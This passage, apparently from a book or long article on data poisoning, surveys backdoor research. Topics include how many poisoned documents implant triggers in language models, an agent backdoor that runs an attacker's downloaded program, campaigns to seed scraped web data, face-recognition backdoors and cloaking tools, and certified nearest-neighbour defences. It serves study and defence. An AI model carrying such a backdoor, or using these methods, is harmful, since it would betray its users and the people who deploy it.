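Word scores in a spam filter show why a trigger needs so few examples. Suppose an attacker could get ten messages filed as legitimate in the SpamBayes mailbox described earlier, which has 5,000 messages of each kind. If all ten contain the common word "meeting", that word's score falls only from 0.091 to 0.087. If they instead contain a made-up word that occurs nowhere else, its score is 0, the most innocent possible, ignoring the filter's correction for rare words. The score would still be 0 in a mailbox with a million messages of each kind, because none of the additional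 messages would contain the word.

Neural networks don't keep such counts, but something similar happens in training. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with the label the attacker planted. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the connection. The network learns the trigger as a shortcut, a pattern that goes with a label in the training data but is unrelated to the label's meaning. Shortcuts can also arise by accident, for example when a photographer's watermark appears only on pictures of horses.

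Clean examples can even help the attacker, because the model learns from them not to react when the trigger is absent. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in AI agents, found that models did not show the backdoor behaviour on prompts without the trigger as long as clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour tended to appear without the trigger too, and a defender could then easily spot it.

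*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make a model answer in German when the user's name was Michael. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers rose to 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell back to 0% when all of them were. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones could strengthen the backdoor, while twenty times as many poisoned examples with no clean ones produced at most 4% German answers. A company that dilutes suspicious data with clean data may therefore make a backdoor more effective.

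### A share of the data or a fixed number

If clean examples do so little to counteract a trigger, the attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Researchers had long stated the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues objected that this makes experiments hard to compare, because the same percentage can give very different success rates on datasets of different sizes.

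The difference is very large for language models. A language model is also a classifier by the definition used for the door, because its input is the text so far and its label is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) might learn from 260 billion tokens of text. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that text would have to plant 260 million tokens, and larger models would require more.

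Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random in the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

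The poisoning was meant to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers gave each trained model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of 50 already indicated visibly degraded text.

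With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, the backdoor worked about equally well and appeared at a similar stage of training. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

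Souly and colleagues then took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

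The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate.

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, though, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. The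 survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) is less cautious, presenting the result as a general finding that the number of poisoned samples matters and the rate does not.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Later experiments mostly agree that clean data does not dilute a backdoor in any simple way, but the number of poisoned examples required varies widely. *MetaBackdoor* needed only 90 for an average success rate of 91% with its length trigger. *SilentCall* reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. The poisoned share of the fine-tuning data did not predict success. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, however little clean data there was, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed.

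The LessWrong forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports the opposite for an attack that plants attitudes, such as a fondness for Catholicism when the prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. The attack was as effective with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000, which the researchers take as evidence that the percentage matters. On its own, that comparison would also fit a fixed threshold below 2,000 poisoned examples. The attack is a problem for filters either way, since it survived both paraphrasing of the data and the removal of anything that might relate to the subject.

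Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a harmful behaviour and the later stages of training, two gaps left by Souly and colleagues. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model in three further stages, on clean data, to be an agent that types commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur on that company's machines without any action by the attacker.

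The backdoor survived, and with the file-path trigger the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The middle model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With the rare string as the trigger, the largest model did so on 10.5%. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the rate look high. If all prompts were equally susceptible, an 8% chance per attempt would produce a rate of 93%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

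This attack took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack. In a test with the rare string and only 2,500 documents, the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%, although this was a single run. A dangerous behaviour may therefore need far more than the few hundred documents that may be enough for a crude one. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible, but they gave all their models the same amount of text, so they did not test whether the required number of documents stays constant as the data grow.

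Poison also has to reach the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments posted on web pages would do so. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. Of the comments they inserted into copies of those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of these then passed the filters that remove low-quality pages. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.13% per page, so getting 250 documents into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages, which is a lot to do by hand but feasible with a program.

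Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison, the kind used in the 250-document experiment, but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

Graf and colleagues also planted preferences, such as for Boeing over Airbus, and in this case later training weakened the attack. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the planted preference 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning on clean conversations, the difference was 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. One possible reason is that a preference shows up in ordinary conversation, where clean training can change it, whereas a backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears.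 But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### Campaigns to poison scraped data

Activists who want to spoil AI models in general face a different problem from an attacker with a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models become at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε of their training data grows. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

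Δ = C·ε<sup>a</sup>

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The share governs the damage here, so a fixed number of bad documents does less and less harm as the dataset grows.

Simple theory gives an exponent of a = 2. A little poison shifts the model's weights by an amount proportional to ε, and since the loss is flat at its lowest point, the extra loss grows with the square of the shift. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would then cut the damage by a factor of 10,000. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that rare, extreme examples carry some of the useful information in the data. A learner can reduce the influence of poison by limiting the influence of extreme values, but it then loses some of this information. In their mathematical model, this trade-off can bring the exponent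 below 2. With an exponent of 1, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would cut the damage only by a factor of 100.

The Poison Fountain campaign, which began in January 2026, attempts this kind of general damage. According to Landymore, its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and it promises a practically endless supply of faulty code. That code may still make up only a small share of a company's training data, because crawlers may skip the pages and filters may remove them. If it behaves like the poison in Halder and colleagues' experiments, a small share will do little. No one appears to have published a measurement of the campaign's effect on a trained model.

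A larger group has formed on the discussion site Reddit, where the forum r/poison had 46,000 followers by August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups post false stories in the style of first-person accounts, which AI companies value as data. They once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But an AI search summary can draw on web pages retrieved when someone asks a question, so a false post can change the answer without changing the model. The incident is therefore not evidence that the posts have affected any model's training.

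## Poisoning face recognition

So far, the office door has used a single classifier that labels each photo "Ana" or "stranger". Real face recognition systems divide this work among several programs, and a company can usually enrol a new employee without retraining any of them. An attacker can therefore plant poison in several places.

### From camera to match

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe a typical system, which handles a photo in four steps:

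1. **Detection.** A neural network finds the face in the picture and marks landmarks such as the eyes. The system then crops, turns and scales the face so that the eyes are always in the same place.
2. **Live-face check.** A second network judges whether the camera is looking at a living person or at a printed photo or a screen.
3. **Feature extraction.** A third network, the extractor, turns the face into a list of features, 512 numbers in this case. Its training brings photos of the same person close together in feature space and keeps different people apart.
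4. **Comparison.** The system measures the distance between these features and a template, the features it stored when the person enrolled. If the distance is below a threshold, the faces match.

A door lock or a phone compares a face with the template of the one person the user claims to be, while a search service compares it with everyone in a database and returns the closest entries.

The single number in the door example corresponds to the extractor's output. Ana's template might be 2, and the door might open for any face whose number is within 1 of that. The extractor learned from other people's faces, and its training data may not have included Ana's, so the classifier is the extractor, the templates and the threshold together.

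Poison can enter a face recognition system through the images that train one of its networks, a template that it updates with use, or photos that a search service scrapes from the web. The people who poison scraped photos are often the people in them, trying not to be recognised.

### Sunglasses as a trigger

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studies an attacker who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only add a few labelled images. An employee who helps collect the photos could add them.

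Their data came from YouTube videos and contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, after they left out everyone with fewer than 100 images. They trained a network from scratch to give each image one of the 1,283 names. Trained without poison, the network got 97.83% of test images right.

The simplest attack added five copies of one person's photo to the training data under another person's name, each with slight random noise. In all ten runs, the network gave the wrong name to the original photo and to 20 further noisy copies, while its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. These tests used near-copies of the planted photo, so they do not show that the network would also misidentify the person in front of a camera.

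To let anyone impersonate the target, the attacker needs a trigger. Chen and colleagues first blended a pattern k into a photo x:

αk + (1 − α)x

A pattern of random noise is hard to see when it is blended into an image at a weight (α) of 0.2. The attackers added 115 such images to the training data, labelled with the target's name. They then tested the network on images with the pattern blended in at α = 0.5, and it identified 97% of them as the target.

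People can't blend noise into their own faces in front of a camera, so the researchers also pasted pictures of glasses onto faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 planted images gave a success rate of about 90%. The attack worked about as well when the glasses were 80% transparent in the planted images, and so hard to notice, but fully visible in the test images. Black-framed reading glasses cover less of the face and needed far more planted images. When these were transparent, 57 images gave a success rate of only 7% even with the large frames, although 577 were enough for over 90% with every pattern tested. Glasses other than those used in the planted images never set off the backdoor.

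The researchers then tested real glasses. Five friends had their photos taken from five angles, once in sunglasses and once in reading glasses. To test each person, the researchers planted the photos of the other four, along with up to 180 digitally edited images. With sunglasses and 40 planted images in all, the network classified every photo of two people as the target. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 planted images. With reading glasses and 80 planted images, the success rate was at least 20%, or one photo in five, for each person. The experiment shows that ordinary glasses can work as a trigger, but five people are too few to estimate how often they do.

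The 57 planted images are only 0.01% of this training set, but they make up a larger share of the images with the target's name. People in the dataset had about 470 images on average, and the network trained on 90 images per person in each pass over the data. For an average target, about ten of those 90 would have been planted.

Chen and colleagues also tried three simple defences. Counting the images under each name did not help, because the counts were already very uneven. Discarding the 5% of images farthest from the average of the whole training set removed none of the planted ones in the two attacks they checked. They also took a network trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. This made some triggers less effective. A faint cartoon pattern, for example, needed 1,154 planted images instead of 230 to succeed more than 90% of the time. But 11 images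 were enough for the random noise pattern, so starting from a clean network is not a dependable defence.

### One poisoned network in a chain

Chen's network had a fixed list of names, and the attacker could choose one as the target. A modern extractor has no such list in use, because it usually has to recognise people who were not in its training set. Le Roux and colleagues showed that planted images can still give it a backdoor. These images all show the trigger and carry the name of one person in the training set, so the extractor learns to give similar features to every face with the trigger. An insider then enrols at the company while wearing the trigger, and anyone else who wears it matches the insider's template.

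This attack needs an accomplice. With one, its success rate reached 100% on extractors tested alone. The researchers also tried to make a trigger that would match the templates of people who had enrolled normally, but the success rate never exceeded 15.2%.

In a complete system, the trigger also has to get past the detector and the live-face check. Le Roux and colleagues assembled 20 different systems from public networks, poisoned one network at a time and calculated

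survival rate = share of faces detected × share passed as live × share of pairs matched

With a small patch in the corner of the face and a poisoned extractor, the formula gave 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%, for one system. That system's live-face check rejected about four out of five faces with the patch, although nobody had trained it to detect patches. The formula includes this check only once, but the insider and the attacker both have to pass it, so the formula is most accurate if the insider can keep trying to enrol.

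A faint wave pattern across the whole face did better, with a survival rate of 71.3%. But some of this has little to do with poisoning, because a clean extractor already matched 89.6% of pairs of different people when both faces had the wave pattern. Poisoning raised this only to about 95%. With the patch, poisoning raised the match rate from 2.9% to 97.8%, which is much better evidence of a planted backdoor.

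Poisoning the detector gave the highest survival rate in this system, 93.4%, even though the detector plays no part in telling people apart. The trigger made it misplace the landmarks as if the face were turned by 30 degrees, so the system cropped and straightened the face wrongly. The later networks were trained only on properly aligned faces, and they classified nearly all the skewed ones as live and gave them similar features. Securing the extractor alone would therefore not be enough to protect the system.

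The researchers then reduced the amount of poison in the extractor's training data. On one network, the patch still worked at least 99% of the time when 0.05% of the images were poisoned, but at most 4.2% of the time at 0.01%. The network trained on 1,024 images per step, so a poisoned image appeared about every second step at the higher rate and every tenth step at the lower. Le Roux and colleagues think the network forgot the trigger during the longer gaps. Chen's sunglasses had worked at about 0.01%, with a different network and a much larger trigger, so the threshold is not general.

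Le Roux and colleagues suggest limiting the number of training images per person. In a set of a million images with at most 100 per person, for example, poison under a single name could not exceed 0.01% of the set. They also tested a defence based on their observation that a network learns a poisoned identity unusually fast. Every 500 training steps, the defence removes the person the network recognises best, until ten people are gone. On five extractors, this eliminated the backdoor by step 3,000 with little effect on accuracy. It also removed nine people whose images were not poisoned, which does no harm when the training faces belong to strangers, but a company could not remove its own customers this way.

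### Sticky notes and live-face checks

For a physical test, Le Roux and colleagues used a hand-held beige sticky note as the trigger. They photographed it from 20 angles, poisoned an extractor with these pictures and tested ten people over two days. About 70% of the pairs matched when both photos came from the same day, but only about 20% matched when they came from different days, probably because lighting and other conditions had changed. The lower figure is more relevant to an insider who enrols well before the attacker arrives. The trigger also failed if the person's fingers covered two sides of the note or someone had drawn on it.

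In another, more reliable physical attack, the researchers poisoned a detector so that it reported a face wherever a certain printed pattern appeared. When the insider and the attacker both held up the same print, the system compared the prints instead of their faces, and the survival rate was above 95%.

Live-face checks are networks too, and an attacker can poison them directly. In tests by Le Roux and colleagues, poisoning 10% of the training images made two such networks accept nearly every fake face with a visible trigger. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki tried to hide the poison in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025). They took a picture of a face on a screen, which the check should reject, and embedded its features in photos of live faces without visibly changing them. The photos kept their correct label, "live", and training on them was meant to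 make the network accept the fake.

On a dataset of 165 people, the attack reached a 100% success rate on two different networks, but only after the researchers replaced 50% or 60% of the live images with poisoned ones. On a second dataset, its highest success rate was 43%, with 80% of the images replaced. An attacker who controls that much of the training data has little need for a subtle method. In one of the two successful cases, the network's average error rate also rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which a careful operator might notice.

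### Templates that drift

Ana will age, change her hair and perhaps start wearing glasses, until her original template no longer matches her face. Some systems therefore update a template with new photos of the person. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) reports that Apple's Face ID, for example, could update the template after a successful unlock, or after a failed one if the user promptly entered the right passcode.

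An impostor can exploit these updates without going near the network's training data. In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, worked out how many fake faces this would take. Their template c is the average of the features of n enrolled photos. When the system accepts a new face x with enough confidence, it replaces the template with

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

Suppose Ana's template is 2, n is 10, and the system updates the template with any face whose value is within 1 of it. Carl's face, at 7, is too far away to match. But if he holds up a doctored print with a value of 3, the template moves to 2 + 1/10 = 2.1. A print at 3.1 then moves it to 2.2. After 40 prints the template is at 6, and the door opens for Carl's own face because it is now within 1 of the template.

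This calculation keeps n at 10, so the system gradually forgets the old photos. If n instead grows by one with each new face, every update moves the template less than the last, and Carl needs about 560 prints. In general, let D be the distance the template has to move and d the largest distance at which a face still updates it. The attacker then needs at least

nD/d fakes if n is fixed, and n(e<sup>D/d</sup> − 1) if n grows

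A growing n makes the attack much harder, but the template also adapts more slowly to real changes in Ana's face.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on webcam photos of 40 people, with each person attacking every other. With n fixed at 10, the system initially accepted an impostor about 1% of the time. This rate rose to 10–20% after five fakes and to nearly 50% for most victims after ten. After five fakes, victims could still get in about as often as before, but after ten the system rejected many of them. Halving the number of enrolled photos halved the number of fakes needed.

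The experiment assumed that the attacker knew the victim's template and that the victim did not use the system in the meantime. It also used a simple recognition method that is now obsolete. However, the researchers had set the threshold for updates so strictly that, for most people, genuine photos caused no update, and the fakes still did because the attacker had calculated them to fall just inside the threshold.

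### Borrowing someone else's template

Lovisotto and colleagues gave the attacker less information and used neural networks to extract facial features. Their attacker has one photo of the victim and can stand in front of the camera, but does not know the stored template. The attacker wears coloured glasses with a pattern that shifts their features towards the victim's. Each new pair alters the features a little less, so the accepted faces gradually move from the victim's features to the attacker's. The attacker wants the system to accept them without glasses while still accepting the victim, who would otherwise become suspicious and enrol again.

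The researchers simulated this by drawing the glasses onto existing photos. They used 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, three networks and ten enrolled photos per victim, and counted an attack as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photos without glasses. When the attacker knew the network, over 70% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. When the attacker calculated the glasses on a different network, about 15% did. Most failures in that case came from glasses that never got the attacker accepted.

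The way the system compared faces also made a large difference. A single attempt succeeded in only 1–4% of cases when the system compared a new face with the equally weighted average of all the stored photos, but in 38–61% when it compared the face with the closest stored photo. Relying on the closest photo has the same weakness as the first version of Ana's door.

Lovisotto and colleagues' countermeasure checks the direction of the updates. An attacker has to keep pushing the template towards their own face, whereas genuine changes should be more varied. The system takes the differences between the template and two successive new photos, then calculates the cosine of the angle between these differences, as gradient matching does with gradients. A high cosine means that both photos push the template in a similar direction, so if it exceeds a threshold, the system treats it as a sign of an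 attack and removes the suspicious photos.

The test included over a million genuine updates. With the threshold set so that the false alarm rate equalled the rate of missed pairs of poisoned photos, both rates were between 5% and 8%, depending on the network. The system detected over 99% of attacks at the second injected photo, at which point it accepted the attacker less than 6% of the time. These figures are for the system that averages the stored photos. The check needs two updates to make a comparison, which may be too late for a system that uses the closest photo.

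False alarms were more common for people wearing glasses, at 11–15%, because glasses, especially sunglasses, also shift the features in a consistent direction. The countermeasure would therefore be most likely to reject updates when someone's appearance had really changed.

### Photos altered by their owners

Companies such as Clearview AI have collected billions of photos from the web to identify strangers. In response, researchers have built tools that let people poison their own photos before posting them.

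Suppose Ana alters her online photos so that a feature extractor maps them to 9 instead of 2, although they look the same to her friends. A search company stores the photos under her name. When a street camera later takes her picture, the extractor still maps her face to 2, and the closest entry in the database belongs to someone else. This is a clean-label attack because her photos carry her real name, but it has to work for every future picture of her, not just one.

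*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) calculates the alteration, called a cloak, much as in feature collision. It selects a photo of a dissimilar person and alters the user's photo so that its features are as close to those of the selected photo as a fixed limit on visible change allows. The other person need not be in the search company's database.

In the researchers' experiments, cloaks gave complete protection when the user and the company had the same extractor. With different extractors the protection was weaker, but it rose to at least 95% when the researchers calculated the cloaks on an extractor trained to resist small changes. They also tested commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++, using 50 cloaked and 32 normal photos of one of the researchers. Ordinary cloaks prevented recognition in 100% of cases on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's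 and 0% on Face++'s, while the improved cloaks prevented it in 100% of cases on all three.

Shan and colleagues also found that protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photos in the database were uncloaked, which can easily happen when friends and employers post pictures too. Protection was 68% when the database contained only two people, because there were fewer wrong identities that the user's real face could match. It was 64% against an extractor trained very thoroughly to resist small changes, unless the user accepted a more visible cloak.

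*LowKey* (2021) describes a similar tool, which its developers found highly effective against commercial services. The tool calculates its changes on several extractors at once, so they are more likely to work on an unknown one.

### The model trainer moves second

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such tool can provide lasting protection. A user has to choose an alteration before posting a photo and cannot change it once a company has copied the photo, but the company can choose how to process the copy at any later time. The alteration would have to defeat every extractor developed while the user's face remains recognisable, which may be for decades.

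Better tools do not solve the problem, because a company that gets around last year's tool can build its database from last year's photos and ignore newer ones until it can deal with those too. Glasses worn to fool a camera are different, because the company must deploy its system before the wearer chooses the glasses.

The researchers tested Fawkes and LowKey on a dataset of over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity altered all of their training photos, and the system tried to identify them in unaltered test photos by finding the nearest training photo in feature space. With an older feature extractor, the system misidentified 55–77% of these test photos, compared with 8% for people who had not altered their photos.

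The company's first option is to adapt its system to the tools. Both tools were public, so the researchers ran them on photos of half the celebrities and trained the extractor to recognise each person in both the original and the altered versions. Afterwards, people who used the tools were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The researchers also trained a separate network that detected altered photos of people absent from its training data, with precision and recall of 99.8%. A company could use such a detector to discard altered photos if it had unaltered ones of the same person, and police could use it to find people trying to avoid recognition.

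The model trainer's other option is to wait for a newer extractor that the poisoned photos don't fool. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, fooled only the extractor it was designed for. The April 2021 update fooled several others, but not two newer ones, MagFace and a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the adapted CLIP.

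Some of these "newer" extractors are no newer than the tools. MagFace came out a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the alterations fail on unfamiliar designs than that they become less effective over time. A separate test on ordinary photos gives more direct evidence of a decline over time, because changes calculated to fool the leading image classifiers of 2015 had almost no effect on classifiers from several years later.

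Switching to a better tool did not restore protection either. The updated Fawkes cloak could completely fool one extractor on its own, but when half of a person's photos had the original cloak and half had the updated one, that extractor was wrong only 6% of the time. A single unaltered photo also substantially weakened the protection. Many people already had unaltered photos online before these tools existed, and a company could match new pictures against those.

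Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that they used tidy datasets with only one person altering photos at a time, which may have made recognition easier than in practice. They also leave open whether a tool could use a secret random element for each user, so that a company could not learn to counter it by running its own copy. This would not help against a company that waits for better recognition models.

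Moving first is less of a disadvantage for someone like Carl, who needs the door to open only once, than for Ana, who needs her altered photos to work for as long as someone might want to identify her. Once Carl has got in, a better network that would have kept him out a year later does not help the company.

### What the toolmakers reply

The developers of these tools had already conceded much of this. Shan and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof, and called it a first step. They designed it against companies that track people in bulk, not against someone determined to find one person, and recommended that users also remove uncloaked photos from the web. The developers of LowKey warned that specially built systems might get around it and urged users to stay careful about what they post. The developers of a third tool, *FoggySight* (2020), wanted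 people to be able to keep using their photos, and considered other methods more suitable for those who need stronger privacy.

Their best reply is therefore that imperfect protection is still worth having. A company may not bother to adapt if few people use the tools, and being hard to identify has some value even if it does not last. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a 2023 commentary in ICLR Blogposts, accepts the argument of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues but still favours a technical stopgap, because legislation is slow and differs between countries.

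Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that the tools can reduce people's privacy, since someone who trusts a cloak may post photos they would otherwise have kept offline. They also found that companies can counter the tools without losing accuracy, by using their most accurate extractor for most photos and a more resistant one when the first one's match is uncertain. They see legislation as the only real hope.

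Both sides can be right about different users. Cloaking has little downside for someone who would post the photos anyway, apart from the risk that a detector singles them out. Someone who posts only because of the cloak risks being recognised by any future extractor that the cloak doesn't fool. Fawkes had been downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021. Photos cloaked with its first version are now up to six years old, and the people in them cannot update the copies that companies have already made.

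### Few photos and many people

A face recognition system may have to tell thousands of people apart with only a few photos of each. The template experiments used ten per person, and a company may have just one, taken when the employee enrolled. A few planted photos can therefore outnumber the genuine ones under a name while remaining a tiny share of the whole dataset. Having so few photos per person also makes it difficult to split the data among many separately trained models, as some voting defences do, because most of the models would have no photo of a given person.

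Filters have a similar problem, because they need enough clean photos of a person to establish what is normal. When Ana cloaks all her photos, no photo under her name shows her real features, so none stands out. Lowering the filter's threshold would catch more poison, but it would also flag more clean photos of people who have grown a beard or been photographed in poor light.

The people a face recognition system identifies also supply much of its data. A user who enrols in sunglasses may be an insider preparing a backdoor or may just wear sunglasses, and the photo's label is correct either way. Checking a passport at enrolment would confirm the user's name, but not whether the sunglasses are a trigger.

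## What it means to demand support before deciding

A filter has to tell poisoned examples from clean ones, and it may miss some. Another kind of defence tolerates poison in the training set but prevents a few examples from deciding the classifier's answer. Carl got through the first version of Ana's door because a single photo decided how the classifier labelled his face. If the door had opened only when many training photos supported the label "Ana", he would have had to plant many photos to get in.

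The support for an answer is the number of training points, or separately trained models, that back it. The simplest way to count points is to use k-nearest neighbours, a classifier that finds the k training points closest to an input and gives the input their most common label. Ana's first door used this method with k = 1.

### The argument in three premises

Suppose that label A has the most support for some input and label B comes second. The margin is the difference between the two. The argument for demanding support has three premises:

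1. Changing one training example lowers the margin by at most c votes.
2. The margin on the clean data is m.
3. The attacker changes at most n examples, and c × n is less than m.

After the attack, the margin is at least m − cn, which is above zero, so the answer is still A. Other labels started further behind A than B did, so they cannot win either. This holds whatever the planted examples look like and however much the attacker knows.

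For example, suppose an input's 11 nearest neighbours vote 9 to 2 for A, and an attacker plants a point labelled B right beside the input. The new point becomes one of the 11 nearest, and the farthest of the old neighbours drops out. In the worst case that neighbour was labelled A, so the vote becomes 8 to 3 and the margin falls from 7 to 5, so c is 2. A second planted point makes the vote 7 to 4, a third makes it 6 to 5, and a fourth makes it 5 to 6, which flips the answer to B.

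The attacker may need more than four planted points. If the two neighbours labelled B are the farthest, the first two planted points only replace those B votes with other B votes, so the attacker needs six to flip the answer. Deleting a neighbour labelled A can also lower the margin by two, because the twelfth-nearest point takes its place and may be labelled B.

The defender can also demand more than a simple lead, for example by having the classifier answer only if at least 9 of the 11 neighbours agree. This makes it harder for the attacker to get Carl let in, because B has to go from two votes to nine, which takes seven insertions. But it also makes it easier to lock Ana out, because a single insertion can make the vote 8 to 3, and then the classifier abstains.

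### When the premises hold

The limit of two votes per example holds only if the planted examples affect only the vote. In a face recognition system, the extractor determines which photos are close together, and Le Roux and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison the extractor. If a few planted images can change the extractor, they can change all 11 neighbours at once.

The choice of k must also be protected from poisoning. Developers often choose k by cross-validation, which tries several values on held-out parts of the training data and keeps the most accurate one. Planted examples are included in that data, so they can affect which value is chosen. If they changed k from 11 to 1, one more planted point could flip the answer. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) describes a method that covers this case by analysing the cross-validation together with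 the final vote.

A large margin requires many clean examples that resemble the input and have the same label. Ana, who has two training photos, could never win a vote among 11 neighbours.

The defender usually can't measure the margin on clean data, because the only data available may already contain poison. But the argument also works in reverse. If the vote on the actual data is 9 to 2 for A and at most three examples have changed, undoing those changes would leave A ahead. The clean data would therefore have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

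The limit on how many changes the attacker can make is an assumption that the dataset cannot confirm. A defender can calculate that an answer withstands three changes, but that calculation doesn't show whether the attacker made more than three.

### Certificates from counting neighbours

The largest number of changes that an answer is sure to withstand is its certified radius. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that for nearest-neighbour voting it is at least

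⌈(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> + t)/2⌉ − 1

where s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding up. The value of t is 1 if the classifier settles a tie between the two in favour of A, and 0 otherwise. A vote of 9 to 2 gives a radius of 3 either way. With a single neighbour the vote is 1 to 0 and the radius is 0, which is why one photo was enough for Carl. Jia and colleagues count an altered example as one change, whereas Levine and Feizi count it as two.

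The formula also applies to a variant in which all training points within a fixed distance of the input vote. Here an inserted point adds a vote for B without pushing out a vote for A, so an attacker who can only insert would need eight points to overturn a 9 to 2 vote. An attacker who can alter examples can turn an A vote into a B vote with each change, so the certified radius is still 3.

Jia and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 5,000 neighbours for the first. A unanimous vote of 5,000 can withstand only about 2,500 changes, and withstanding 1,000 requires a margin of about 2,000 votes. The researchers compared the methods with bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation, which take votes among separately trained models, after adjusting all four to have similar clean accuracy. On MNIST with 1,000 changed examples, the fixed-distance method's certified accuracy was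 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's.

Part of this advantage came from certifying several inputs together. Suppose two inputs have different labels, each with a margin of 5, and the attacker can alter three examples. The attacker could flip either answer alone, so separate certificates would cover neither. To flip one answer, the attacker must turn all three examples into votes for the runner-up, and at least two of them must previously have been votes for the winner. No example can vote for both labels, so flipping both answers would require altering at least four examples. At least one answer is therefore safe. On MNIST, this reasoning raised certified accuracy by 15.1% at 1,000 changes.

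The certificates depend heavily on how the system measures distance. To keep the features free of poison, Jia and colleagues mostly used a fixed formula that describes the directions of edges in an image. When they used the image model CLIP on CIFAR-10 instead, certified accuracy at 500 changes rose by 43.0% for the 5,000-neighbour method. But they had to assume that nobody had poisoned the 400 million captioned images CLIP learned from. Carlini and colleagues later showed that an attacker could cheaply plant images in a web collection of that size.

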